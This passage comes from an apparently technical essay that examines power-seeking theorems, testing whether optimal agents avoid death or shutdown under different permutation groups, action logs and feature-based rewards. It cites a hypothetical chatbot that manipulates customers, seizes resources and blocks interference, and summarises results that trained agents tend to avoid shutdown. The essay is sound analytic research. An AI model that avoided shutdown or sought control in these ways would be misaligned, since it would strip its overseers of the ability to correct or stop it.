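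The log removes survival's majority of outcomes only if it records as many presses by a dead agent as a living agent makes. Suppose that a living agent makes n presses, that each sequence of presses leads to a different ending, and that the log records the first j presses of a dead agent. The share of outcomes in which the agent survives is then 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 2ʲ). With n = 10, this share is 1,024/1,025 if the log stops at death and one half if it records all ten presses. If the log misses only the tenth press, the share is two-thirds.

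In Gallow's game of daily prizes, taking a prize ends the game, so the log stops. If the agent kept making a recorded choice every day after taking its prize, half of all plans would begin by taking the first prize.

If each outcome is a complete log that records every action, any two actions tie. The comparison between death and survival then depends on how many actions lead to each, and they tie only if those numbers are equal. In the Montezuma's Revenge example, four of the five first actions are fatal. A complete log gives each action the same number of histories, so a fatal action is best in four-fifths of the orbit.

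### Pictures, moves and endings

Turner has compared three kinds of goal in an environment that shows where these results come from. An agent sees a picture of four pixels, each black or white, and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later moves no longer affect the picture. For each kind of goal, Turner compares flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first.

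| What the agent's goal can distinguish | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Turner's verdict on convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of moves and pictures | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | none |
| Sequences of pictures | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | strong |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | moderate |

When outcomes are sequences of pictures, which Turner calls observation histories, death leaves one possible sequence. An agent that flips pixel 2 has 49 free moves left with four choices each, and every choice shows up in the picture, which gives 4⁴⁹ sequences, or about 3 × 10²⁹. For each of them, a permutation swaps it with the death sequence and leaves everything else in place. These swaps meet the conditions for an n-fold majority with n = 4⁴⁹. The same argument doesn't work in the other direction, because no permutation can map all the surviving sequences to the single death sequence.

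If the agent maximises its long-run average reward over states, only the final picture and the alive-or-dead marker matter. Each available swap exchanges the dead ending with one living ending. Turner counts 16 living endings, one for each possible picture, but half of these cannot occur. Each move flips exactly one pixel, so after a fixed number of moves the number of black pixels is always even or always odd. This leaves eight living endings, so the guaranteed factor is 8 rather than 16. Each extra move multiplies the number of picture sequences by four, while the number of possible final pictures stays at eight.

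When the goal can also depend on the agent's moves, a dead agent has as many possible histories as a living one, because its moves are still recorded even though they don't affect the picture. A single permutation now swaps the entire branches that start with pixel 1 and pixel 2. It turns every utility function that favours pixel 1, and therefore dying, into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so every orbit contains equal numbers of each. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such goals will tend to look like random twitching. Chance events could complicate this, because the branches match only if their lotteries match, but Turner doubts that interesting convergence would reappear.

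Leaving out the moves changes the result from a tie to a majority of 10²⁹ to one because the pictures still record a living agent's moves, but not a dead agent's. Most of the surviving sequences differ only in the order in which the agent flipped the pixels on its way to one of the same eight endings. Someone who dismisses the tie because nobody cares which buttons a dead agent presses should be almost as wary of the majority, which depends on agents caring about the order of the flips. Turner suggests that drawing a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than drawing a random reward function, but that follows only if the draw can give every order of flips its own value.

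### The chatbot's two worlds

Turner first answered the blog by saying that "really weird modelling choices" can make POWER give weird results, and that the newer theorems no longer need independent rewards. Ofer replied that the modelling choices need not be weird, because if a state specifies the location of every atom, its complexity alone can make different actions lead to different states.

The newer theorems don't help on a regular tree either. For any distribution over rewards that gives one branch more POWER than another, swapping the two branches produces a distribution that favours the other branch by the same amount. The tie that Ofer found for independent rewards therefore also holds within every orbit of distributions. Particular distributions can still break the tie, as TurnTrout pointed out, but then the result comes from the choice of distribution.

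The argument continued in the comments on a follow-up post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, in which Turner argues that the way a built agent encodes states and actions determines the outcomes. Ofer gave the example of a chatbot that acts as a salesperson. Each episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text that either side has written. Ofer asked whether that text includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the text continues after the conversation has ended, and POWER is the same whatever the chatbot does.

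Turner agreed and saw no problem, because in this setting no goal is useful for most others. Ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner thought this confused two models. In the model that contains only text, the chatbot can always write another message, and nothing that happens in the world affects that ability. If people could switch the chatbot off for saying strange things, some branches would end early and the tree would no longer be regular.

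Ofer then specified that the state was the position of every atom in a world like Earth, that the chatbot's words appeared in that world as if by magic, and that the reward was the money the customer paid. Turner answered that this world has the same structure as a machine that writes one string after another into numbered slots. Relabelling a model's states cannot change what optimal agents tend to do in it. If most goals led to world takeover in the atom model, most goals in the slot model would favour the particular strings that correspond to takeover, and nobody thinks they do.

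This settles the count over all permutations, because the two trees are the same tree with different labels, but it doesn't settle what a salesperson chatbot would do. "More money from the customer" is a simple goal in the atom model. Its counterpart in the slot model is a bizarre list of strings that nobody would write down as a goal, so a person who expects simple goals will expect different behaviour from the two machines. In reply, Ofer made no claim about most reward functions and proposed weighting each one by the chance of meeting an AI system that pursues it, which would favour goals with short descriptions. Turner accepted that POWER could use such a weighting but was not convinced that it would produce convergence here.

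### Adding a log to any world

Ofer then generalized the example to environments of any size by adding an "action logger", a device that records every action and affects nothing else. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the new state graph is a regular tree, and most reward functions no longer favor survival. Ofer found it absurd that adding such a device could make the instrumental convergence thesis stop applying.

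Turner answered that the thesis really doesn't hold for goals over the logged states, because these are a different and more expressive class of goals. When the state includes a log, a designer can reward any sequence of actions by giving 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. This is often much harder without a log. Turner challenged Ofer to write a reward over ordinary Pac-Man states that makes an optimal player begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such rewards exist, but they are hard to find.

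The goals that the agent could have had before someone installed the logger still exist in the new model, where they give the same reward whatever the log contains. A distribution over these goals favours survival exactly as much as it did before, but it no longer treats all the new states alike.

In the two-step game, an agent that values death, *a* and *b* at 10, 5 and 0 in some order has six possible goals. In the logged game, each of these goals gives both dead outcomes the same value, as in (5, 5, 10, 0), where the first two entries are the dead outcomes. As with the three death screens, the six goals now fall into three separate orbits, which here contain 36 goals in total.

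| Goals in the logged game | Favour survival | Favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 that ignore the log | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The 30 that depend on the log | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| All 36 | 14 | 14 | 8 |

Each of the other 30 goals gives the two dead outcomes different values, so an agent with one of these goals cares which button it presses when dead. More of these 30 goals favour death than survival, by the same margin that survival leads among the original six. Turner is therefore right that the original majority is still there, and Ofer is right that it disappears in the full orbit. The logger adds 30 goals to the comparison without changing the behaviour of any agent with one of the original six.

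Ofer objected to treating the log as a special object. A robot might work in a room with a security camera, and the recording would be part of the state. A reward that depended on the recording would then be an ordinary reward over states, not histories. Turner replied that the logger is special because it keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent has been blown up, which no camera can do. Once the robot is dead, its choices can't affect the camera's recording, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies again.

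### Does physics already contain the log?

The most serious version of Ofer's argument replaces the blog and camera with the assumption that the world is deterministic and time-reversible, so that each complete state could have come from only one earlier state. Anyone who knew the exact present state could in principle work out all the earlier ones, then infer the action between each pair of successive states, unless two actions had the same effect. The present state would therefore contain a full log of the agent's actions, even though nobody had chosen to include one.

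Turner accepts this in the three-way comparison. If the dynamics are reversible and the agent observes the whole state, goals over states are much like goals over action histories. Reversibility is not enough if the agent sees only part of the state, because two histories that differ in the position of some atoms inside a wall can produce the same observations, and a goal over observations must then value them equally.

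For the final state to record the whole history, each state must have only one possible predecessor. Reversible actions don't guarantee this. Every flip in the pixel game can be undone, but the final picture doesn't show the order of the flips. Recording the history also requires enough possible states. With two actions at each step, a complete log of n steps requires 2ⁿ different states, so a picture with 16 possible patterns cannot record 50 moves. A description of every atom on Earth has more than enough possible states to record any number of choices an agent could make in practice.

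Even in an atom-level log, a dead agent has more than one possible future history only if it keeps making choices that leave different traces. A computer without power makes no choices, so it has only one, while a running machine that still has ten binary choices to make has 1,024. Atom-level detail therefore increases the majority for survival. Ofer conceded that the argument about equal POWER doesn't cover environments where the agent can lose all its influence.

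Ofer got around this by replacing death with confinement. In this version, the robot's moving parts are shut in a box and can't affect anything outside. Ofer argued that this is equivalent to being dead if the box is a small enough part of the world. But the robot can still move about inside, and each movement leaves the atoms in a different arrangement. There are now 1,024 histories in which the robot is confined and 1,024 in which it is free, so a robot with goals drawn evenly from an orbit is as likely to choose the box as freedom.

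The case supports Ofer's complaint about POWER better than it supports any forecast that robots will be docile. A robot sealed in a box has lost nearly all its power in the ordinary sense, but its POWER is the same as it would be outside if every arrangement of atoms has an independent reward. POWER therefore doesn't measure influence under these rewards. This equality is also no evidence that a robot built to clean a house would accept confinement, because its reward would depend on the state of the house.

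### What happens to the incentive

How far a log weakens the forecast that an agent will avoid death depends on how probable it is that the agent's goal depends on the log. Let q be the probability that it doesn't. In the two-step game, suppose that goals which ignore the log are equally likely to give the highest value to death, *a* or *b*, and that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the logged orbits. The agent then chooses survival with probability

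q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/6.

When q is 0.9, this comes to 0.65, close to the two-thirds in the game without a log. With ten presses instead of one, the same q gives a survival probability of about 0.95, while the count over the full orbit is still a tie.

Neither Turner nor Ofer thinks that q is low for real systems. Turner wrote that the goals people might want to give an agent are very structured, and he expected to see convergence in practice even though it disappears for most unstructured goals over logged states. They disagreed about whether a preference for simple goals would be enough to produce this convergence. Ofer argued that very few of the goals with short descriptions would depend on an object as small as the log. Turner didn't find this obvious, since "reward 1 if the log begins with these actions" is also a short description.

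The answer probably depends on the log's form. If the log is a text file in a known place, a rule that reads it can be very short. If it consists of the positions of atoms, the rule must first reconstruct the past from the present by running the world's physics backwards. Ofer noted that the difficulty of specifying such rewards depends on how hard this computation is. Under reversible physics, every complete state therefore contains a log, but in a form that few simple goals could use.

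## What changes when other permutations are used?

Instead of splitting or merging outcomes, a modeller can keep the list of outcomes fixed and allow fewer permutations of their values. Turner and Tadepalli define orbits using every permutation of the list, but the counting argument behind their theorem works for any group of permutations. Two modellers who agree about the game, the agent and the outcomes can therefore still disagree about which goals to compare with one another.

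### Four groups for Pac-Man

In the earlier example with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for death, cherry and apple, respectively, a smaller group of permutations splits the six possible utility functions into several smaller orbits. At least as many functions must then lead to survival as to death in each orbit.

| Permutations allowed, besides the identity | Survival : death in each orbit | Verdict |
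|---|---|---|
| All the others | 4:2 | survival, 2 to 1 |
| The two rotations | 2:1, 2:1 | survival, 2 to 1 |
| Swapping death and cherry | 1:1, 1:1, 2:0 | survival, at least 1 to 1 |
| Swapping cherry and apple | 0:2, 2:0, 2:0 | none |

A rotation moves every value one or two places along the list, and values that fall off the end return to the front. One rotation orbit consists of (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), of which only the first favours death. The other orbit also has one function that favours death, so three permutations give the same factor as all six.

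Swapping death and cherry pairs (10, 5, 0) with (5, 10, 0), (10, 0, 5) with (0, 10, 5), and (5, 0, 10) with (0, 5, 10). In each of the first two pairs, one function favors death and the other favors survival. In the third pair, both functions favor survival because the apple has the highest utility in each. The guaranteed factor falls to 1 because the swap matches each function that favors death with only one that favors survival.

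Swapping the two fruits groups the six functions into three pairs, which are the orbits. Both functions in one pair, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), favour death, and both functions in each of the other two pairs favour survival. Neither side therefore has a majority in every orbit, although four of the six functions still favour survival.

Turner and Tadepalli's condition about copies is stricter than the count requires. It allows only swaps, but the two rotations also move death's top value to two different fruits, which is enough for a factor of 2.

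### Outcomes that can trade places

For a maximiser that chooses among single outcomes, the result depends on which outcomes the group of permutations can interchange. Two outcomes are in the same class if some permutation in the group maps one to the other. Death, cherry and apple are all in one class under the group of all six permutations, and also under the group of rotations. A group that only swaps death and cherry puts apple in a separate class, and one that only swaps the two fruits puts death in a separate class.

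Suppose a utility function has a single best outcome, t. Applying a permutation g makes g(t) the best outcome. As many permutations in the group send t to any given member of its class as leave t in place, so each member is the best outcome for an equal share of the functions in the orbit. If the class has *b* members in B and *a* in A, functions that favour B outnumber those that favour A by *b* to *a*.

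Every class contains the best outcome of some utility function. So B has an n-fold orbit majority, among functions with a single best outcome, exactly when every class satisfies

(members in B) ≥ n × (members in A).

When n = 1, every class must have at least as many members in B as in A. Swapping the fruits fails this condition because death's class has one member in A and none in B.

Under this criterion, the size of the group matters only through the classes it produces. With 100 outcomes there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ permutations, but the 100 rotations alone put all the outcomes in one class, so they lead to the same result. If A contains any outcome that no allowed permutation can move, B does not get a majority, even if B has a million members.

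Ties complicate this for some small groups of permutations. Suppose six outcomes, numbered 1 to 6, are arranged in a circle, and only rotations of the circle are allowed. B contains outcomes 1 and 2, and A contains 3 and 5. All six outcomes form one class, and A and B each contain two of them, so B passes the test with n = 1. Suppose also that two neighbouring outcomes have a utility of 10, the other four have a utility of 0, and the agent chooses at random between the best two.

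| Best two outcomes | Side with the higher probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B |
| 2 and 3 | neither |
| 3 and 4 | A |
| 4 and 5 | A |
| 5 and 6 | A |
| 6 and 1 | B |

A leads by three to two. The full group avoids this problem because it always contains a permutation that swaps all of A with an equally large part of B and leaves everything else in place.

### From smaller groups to larger ones

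Suppose that a finite group G contains every permutation in a smaller group H. An orbit under G that contains a parameter also contains everything that H can turn that parameter into, so each orbit under G is a union of non-overlapping orbits under H. If B-favouring parameters outnumber A-favouring ones by a factor of at least n in every orbit under H, adding up the counts shows that they also do so in every orbit under G.

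The converse fails, as swapping the fruits shows. The full group combines the pair that favours death with the two pairs that favour survival, so the total is four to two in favour of survival. This happens because, in the larger orbit, a surplus in one pair can offset a deficit in another.

Two subgroups H₁ and H₂ of a finite group G therefore never strictly contradict each other. Suppose that under H₁, functions favouring B are at least as numerous as those favouring A in every orbit and strictly more numerous in at least one, while under H₂ the same holds with A and B swapped. Each orbit of G is a union of H₁ orbits and also a union of H₂ orbits, so neither A nor B can lead in it, and every orbit of G must be a tie. But the orbit of G containing the H₁ orbit where B strictly leads cannot be a tie, because A leads in none of the other H₁ orbits inside it.

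All permutations of a finite list of outcomes form one finite group, so this covers every choice of permutations once the list is fixed. Choosing a smaller group can weaken or remove a verdict but can't reverse it, whereas splitting outcomes can. For example, if splitting death into three screens gives death the majority, allowing fewer permutations of the five outcomes can't give the majority back to survival.

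### The same verdict as a probability

An n-fold majority under a group G is equivalent to an inequality that holds for every probability distribution that G leaves unchanged:

P(the parameter favours B) ≥ n × P(the parameter favours A).

The uniform distribution over a single orbit is invariant, so the inequality between probabilities applies to it. Multiplying both sides by the size of the orbit turns the probabilities into counts.

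For the other direction, we draw a parameter from any invariant distribution and then apply a permutation chosen uniformly at random from G. The permuted parameter has the same distribution as the original, by invariance. Given the original parameter, it is equally likely to be any member of that parameter's orbit. Within each orbit, a B-favouring result is then at least n times as probable as an A-favouring one, so the same is true overall.

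Every distribution that is invariant under a large group is also invariant under its subgroups, but a subgroup allows others as well. Someone who relies on a small group therefore assumes less about how agents get their goals. Fewer comparisons then have a verdict, because the inequality has to hold for more distributions. In Pac-Man, with the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the four groups allow these probabilities of survival:

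| Permutations that leave the distribution unchanged | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| All six | 2/3 |
| Rotations | 2/3 |
| Swapping death and cherry | from 1/2 to 1 |
| Swapping cherry and apple | from 0 to 1 |

For example, a distribution could give probability 1/3 to each of (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and none to the other three functions. It is far from uniform, but rotations leave it unchanged and the agent still survives with probability 2/3. Another distribution could give probability 0.45 to each of the two functions that favour death and 0.025 to each of the other four. Swapping the fruits leaves this distribution unchanged, but the agent survives with probability only 0.1.

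The classes explain the table. Let w be the probability that the best outcome lies in a given class, and suppose that there is always a single best outcome. Invariance makes each member of the class equally likely to be best, so

P(B) = the sum over all classes of w × (members in B)/(members in the class).

The group determines the second factor but not w. When death is in a class of its own, w for that class is the probability that the agent prefers death, and the modeller must find it another way. The older statistical method of choosing a distribution by its symmetries, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes developed, has the same limit.

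The forum post *Natural Abstraction* (2023) extends this reasoning to arbitrary groups of permutations in a different setting. An agent observes the state of the world, uses an encoder to compress it into one of a limited number of messages, and then acts on the message alone. The encoder determines which lotteries over outcomes the agent can attain, and the question is which encoders agents with different goals would prefer.

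Its main theorem about groups compares two encoders. Suppose some permutation in the group G relabels every lottery attainable with the first encoder as a lottery attainable with the second. Then the second encoder has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution invariant under G. It is also at least as likely to be the best encoder on the menu if the permutations in G map the menu's sets of attainable lotteries to one another.

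The proof adds up the first encoder's value over all permuted versions of a utility function. Relabelling the lotteries and the utility function together leaves the value unchanged, so the relabelled lotteries give the same total, with the terms in a different order. The second encoder can attain all of the relabelled lotteries, so its total is at least as large. The reordering works because combining one member of a group with every member in turn gives each member exactly once, whether the group contains all permutations or only two.

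The post points out that one state can beat another even if the modeller assumes only that swapping the values of those two states leaves the distribution unchanged. A partial converse is that if every invariant distribution gives the second encoder at least as high an expected utility as the first, then any lottery attainable under every relabelling of the first encoder must be a mixture of lotteries attainable under relabellings of the second.

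Ties limit the factor n here, as they do when counting. *Natural Abstraction* gives the extreme case, a distribution that puts all its probability on complete indifference between outcomes. This distribution is invariant under every permutation group and makes every option optimal, so no symmetry can guarantee that B is optimal n times as often as A.

### Permutations that leave training alone

A modeller who already knows something about an agent's goal has a reason to use a smaller group of permutations. Thorstad notes that most power-seeking theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues. One of these, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), uses a smaller group to apply the 2022 theorem to an agent whose training has already ruled out many goals.

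They assume the agent learns a reward function during training, though not necessarily the one its designers used. The learned function must make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and all functions that do so form the training-compatible goal set. After training, the agent enters a new state in which it can shut down or do something else. It has never visited the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from the new one.

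Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states gives another training-compatible reward function, as long as those rewards can't change which action is best during training. These rearrangements form a smaller group than the full permutation group because they keep the reward of every visited state fixed.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative. An agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward many times by returning to that state. Let V be the number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown state's reward must be at least V times the recurrent state's reward. When V is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state the better choice.

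Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can enter a state at once and stay there. Then V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If shutdown is worth 5 and each visit to the other state is worth 0.4, shutting down is better, because staying in the other state is worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4. After the swap, shutting down is worth 0.4 and staying in the other state is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so staying is better.

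Each recurrent state with V above 1 supplies one such swap, and different swaps send the high reward to different states. If there are n of these states, avoiding shutdown has an n-fold orbit majority. The value of n depends on how heavily the agent weights future reward. For example, if the agent first reaches a state on its sixth step and can return only every ten steps, V is about 0.91 at a discount rate of 0.9 and about 1.93 at 0.95, so that state adds to the guaranteed factor only at the higher rate.

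The swaps involve only unvisited states, so the majority holds under the small group. Krakovna and Kramar instead count over all training-compatible permutations of a reward function. That set is a union of orbits under the small group, so the majority holds there too.

Training is also assumed to pick a goal uniformly from the training-compatible set, but the argument only requires that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal's probability unchanged. The distribution can favour any pattern of rewards on the visited states. This weaker assumption also avoids a technical difficulty with the uniform one. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number keeps a goal compatible, so unless rewards have an upper limit, the set is too large to have a uniform distribution.

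The result depends on the agent never having visited the shutdown state in training. If it had, the group would hold that state's reward fixed, and the state would be the only member of its class. Suppose the fixed reward were 10 and all unvisited states had a reward of 0. Shutting down would then remain the best choice under every allowed permutation, so avoiding shutdown would have no orbit majority.

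Invariance over unvisited states also assumes a lot about how agents learn. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their setting with CoinRun, a game in which an agent learns to reach a coin that always lies at the end of the level. When the coin is moved elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end. The agent favours unvisited states that resemble those where it used to find the coin, so swapping their rewards with those of other unvisited states would give a goal that is compatible with training but much less likely to be learned.

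### Permutations that ignore the outcomes

All these groups act on utility or reward functions by moving values between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability is broader and requires only that the permutation group act on the parameters. That is, each permutation must turn parameters into parameters, the identity must change nothing, and combining two permutations must have the same effect as applying them in turn. In their example of a procedure controlled by a number from 1 to 6, the permutations rearrange six numbers that don't stand for different outcomes.

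With infinitely many parameters, this freedom makes the result trivial. Suppose that Pac-Man's utilities can be any whole numbers. Infinitely many utility functions favour death, and infinitely many favour survival. List the first kind as a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the second as b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Then group them in triples:

{a₁, a₂, b₁}, {a₃, a₄, b₂}, {a₅, a₆, b₃}, …

Both lists are infinite, so no function is left over on either side. Suppose the six permutations of three things rearrange the members of every triple and leave alone any function that favours neither side. Each triple is then an orbit in which two functions favour death and one favours survival. Two of the permutations retarget the maximiser from survival to death: one swaps the b in every triple with the first a, and the other swaps it with the second. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem therefore gives death a twofold majority.

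Grouping each a with two b's would give survival the two-to-one majority instead. Groups of 101 could give either side a hundred-to-one majority. The game, the agent and the list of outcomes stay the same in every case.

These contradictory conclusions are consistent with the result about subgroups because no finite group contains both actions. Alternating between the two groupings links more and more functions in an endless chain. A reversal can't happen when the set of parameters is finite, because the set is a union of orbits and a majority in every orbit is therefore a majority of the whole set. If one number leads to death and five lead to survival, an unusual action can leave some orbits without a majority for survival, but it can't give death a majority in every orbit.

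An appendix to Turner and Tadepalli's paper contains a condition, invariance under joint permutation, that would exclude the triples. A procedure meets this condition if relabelling the options and permuting the parameter in the same way leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a utility maximiser, if death is the only best outcome under a parameter θ, then φ(death) must be the only best outcome under φ·θ. Two of the six permutations leave death in place, two map it to the cherry and two map it to the apple. Any action that meets the condition must therefore give survival a two-to-one lead in every orbit with a single best outcome.

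Rules that use only expected utilities satisfy this condition under the ordinary action, but the condition would be too strict for learning algorithms in general. For example, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge. If the designers swap the rewards of an item inside the room and one beyond it, DQN's chances of reaching the two items don't swap. There is still an obvious action on the parameters, which is to swap the rewards, but DQN's behaviour doesn't change under it as a maximiser's would.

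A milder rule would constrain only how permutations act on parameters. If a parameter assigns values to outcomes, a permutation must move each value with its outcome. This excludes the triples without constraining the learning algorithm, and it seems the better rule for utility and reward functions.

It gives no guidance, however, when the parameter doesn't assign values to outcomes, as with the weights of a neural network or a dial with six numbers. Suppose an engineer adds the numbers 7 to 12 to the dial, all of which lead to death. Seven numbers now lead to death and five to survival, so permuting all the numbers leads to death in most cases. The modeller would have to explain why the numbers on the dial are the right things to count.

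### Majorities that run in a circle

With three options, orbit majorities can form a cycle. In the following example, an agent chooses randomly among X, Y and Z, with probabilities that depend on which of three settings it has. The permutations rearrange the settings, so the three settings form one orbit.

| Option | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
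| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

X is more probable than Y in settings 2 and 3, Y is more probable than Z in settings 1 and 3, and Z is more probable than X in settings 1 and 2. Each option therefore has a two-to-one majority over the next. The example comes from an online discussion of the 2022 paper, where it had the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead of the probabilities.

The orbit majority isn't transitive. If most parameter settings make staying on more probable than shutting down, and most make gathering resources more probable than merely staying on, it doesn't follow that most make gathering resources more probable than shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli prove only what they call limited transitivity. If B has a majority over A, then anything at least as probable as B under every parameter setting also has a majority over A, and B has a majority over anything that is never more probable than A.

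The table does not depend on an odd action, even though its settings are not utility functions. The same probabilities arise if each option is an outcome that the agent picks with a probability proportional to its utility. The utilities in the three settings are then (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), which are rotations of one another. The other three assignments form a cycle in the opposite direction, so allowing them as well makes every comparison three to three and removes the cycle.

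But using all permutations doesn't always remove a cycle. *Natural Abstraction* reports a cycle among three encoders, found by computer, in a world with six outcomes. The utilities are 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and every way of assigning them to the outcomes is equally likely. Each encoder has a higher expected utility than the next in the cycle under more of these assignments than it has a lower one.

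The proposed repair replaces the count with a sum. It leaves out the orbit members under which A and B are equally probable, adds up A's probabilities and B's probabilities separately over the rest, and requires B's sum to be at least n times A's. In the table, the probabilities of X, Y and Z each add up to 1, so the three options tie. Sums are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a cycle in which each option strictly leads the next.

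The sum is also more useful than the count for forecasting what an agent will choose. The count gives the probability that a random setting favours B, which can differ widely from the probability that the agent chooses B. Suppose that B has a probability of 0.51 under two settings and 0 under a third, and that A has the remaining probability each time. B is more likely than A under two of the three settings, but an agent with a setting drawn uniformly at random chooses A with probability (0.49 + 0.49 + 1)/3 = 0.66.

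For a rule that only records whether each option is optimal, the two methods agree and cycles can't occur. *Natural Abstraction* states this without a full proof, but a short one exists. Suppose that B has an n-fold majority over A, and C over B, where n is at least 1. Let x be the number of orbit members for which B is optimal and the other two are not, plus the number for which A and C are both optimal and B is not. Adding the two inequalities gives

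(C optimal, A not) + x ≥ n × [(A optimal, C not) + x].

Subtracting x from both sides shows that C has at least an n-fold majority over A. Majorities can therefore be chained for maximisers, provided that the modeller counts how often each option is optimal and not how the agent breaks ties.

Other rules need a stronger form of retargetability for the sum. Whenever a parameter favours A by some probability c, the permuted parameter must favour B by at least c, not merely by some amount. The rules in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about copies meet this condition, because swapping A with a copy of it inside B exchanges the two sets' probabilities. For those rules, B's total probability over an orbit is therefore at least as large as A's, even when the agent chooses at random.

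## Do realistic limits on goals settle the choice?

Using all the permutations of Pac-Man's utilities assumes that the designer can assign any number to any ending. Turner has conceded that people don't set goals this way. They reward Pac-Man for eating dots, a football-playing AI for scoring touchdowns and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Shuffling the rewards in one of these schemes would give some states high rewards and nearly identical states low ones, with no simple rule behind the difference. The set of goals that people specify is therefore not closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging a goal's values can produce a goal outside the set.

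This suggests a way to choose permutations on evidence. A modeller could find out which goals people are able to write down, and count only the rearrangements that lead from one such goal to another. Many written goals are feature-based rewards. They give each feature of a state a weight and add up the results, so states with the same features get the same reward. In symbols, R(s) = α · feat(s), where feat(s) lists the features of state s and α lists their weights. (Turner has since rejected the idea that a trained agent's goal is simply its reward function, but the question of closure arises for whatever goals training produces.)

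### Shapes on a grid

In Turner's main example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid and can go left or right. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the square where it settles matters. It can settle on a triangle or a blank square on the left, or on a circle, a star or a blank square on the right.

If every square can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that going right is optimal in at least half of each orbit. This is because the three squares on the right contain just one full copy of the two on the left, with one square left over. With distinct rewards, the exact share is 3/5, since the best of the five squares is on the right in 3/5 of the permutations.

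Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape. There are three weights to permute, and a blank square is always worth 0. Whenever the triangle's weight makes left strictly better, swapping it with the circle's or the star's weight makes right strictly better, and the two swaps produce different goals. So right is optimal in at least two-thirds of each orbit.

The guarantee rises because of the blank squares. With separate rewards, each copy of the left side needs two squares of its own on the right, and there are only three, so only one copy fits. With shape rewards, no swap changes the value of a blank square, so two copies can share one.

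The two-thirds includes ties. If all the weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square, so neither side has an advantage. If the weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, right is strictly better with probability 7/12, left is strictly better with probability 7/24, and they tie with probability 1/8.

Shapes are not the only features that a designer could use. The same five squares give other verdicts under other features:

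| What the reward depends on | Left offers | Right offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual square | 2 squares | 3 squares | right, 3 to 2 |
| Which shape is on the square | triangle, blank | circle, star, blank | right, 2 to 1 |
| Whether there is any shape | shape, blank | shape, blank | always a tie |
| Whether there is a triangle | triangle, no triangle | no triangle | left or a tie |

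In the last row, no weight on triangles makes going right strictly better. An agent with a positive weight goes left, and one with a negative weight can avoid triangles equally well on either side.

### Permuting states and permuting features

Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to their features. Let φ be a permutation of the states that carries the options on one side into those on the other, and let σ be a permutation of the features. The condition is that, for every state s,

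feat(φ(s)) = σ(feat(s)).

Permuting the states and then taking features must give the same result as taking features and then permuting the features. On the grid, let φ swap the triangle square with the circle square and the two blank squares with each other, and let σ swap "triangle" with "circle". Both orders give "circle" for the triangle square, no shape for either blank square, and "star" for the star square.

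When the condition holds, the reward of φ(s) is α · σ(feat(s)), and s would earn the same reward if we rearranged the weights in α. Moving rewards between states then amounts to moving weights between features. The new goal uses the same features as the old one and is about as easy to write down.

Coordinates can fail this test. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical positions. If going up leads to (0, 1) and going right can lead to (1, 0), swapping the weights turns any goal that favours up into one that favours right, so right has at least half of each orbit. But in another of Turner's grids, the left squares are (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and the right squares are (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both weights are −1, the left squares are worth 1 and 2, and the right squares are worth −1 and −2. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so this goal is the only one in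 its orbit, and it favours left. The goal with both weights equal to 1 is also alone in its orbit, but it favours right. Neither side therefore has a majority in every orbit, even though each has two squares.

Permuting the squares instead of the weights restores a guarantee. Swapping the rewards of (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and those of (−1, −1) and (1, 1), reverses the sign of both weights. The result is still a reward based on coordinates, but it favours the opposite side. If weights of either sign are plausible, every orbit is therefore a tie. This guarantees a ratio of one to one, whereas permuting the weights guaranteed nothing, even though the features and plausible goals are the same in both calculations.

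Crude features can also weaken a strong majority. Suppose an agent can choose between one dead state and 1,000 living ones. When each state has its own reward, rewards favour survival by 1,000 to 1. If the only features are "dead" and "alive", there are only two weights to swap, so the guarantee is 1 to 1. The condition about φ and σ fails here because φ swaps the dead state with one living state and leaves the other 999 "alive", while swapping the features would label those 999 "dead". The 1-to-1 result still holds, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

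### Which rearrangements must be plausible?

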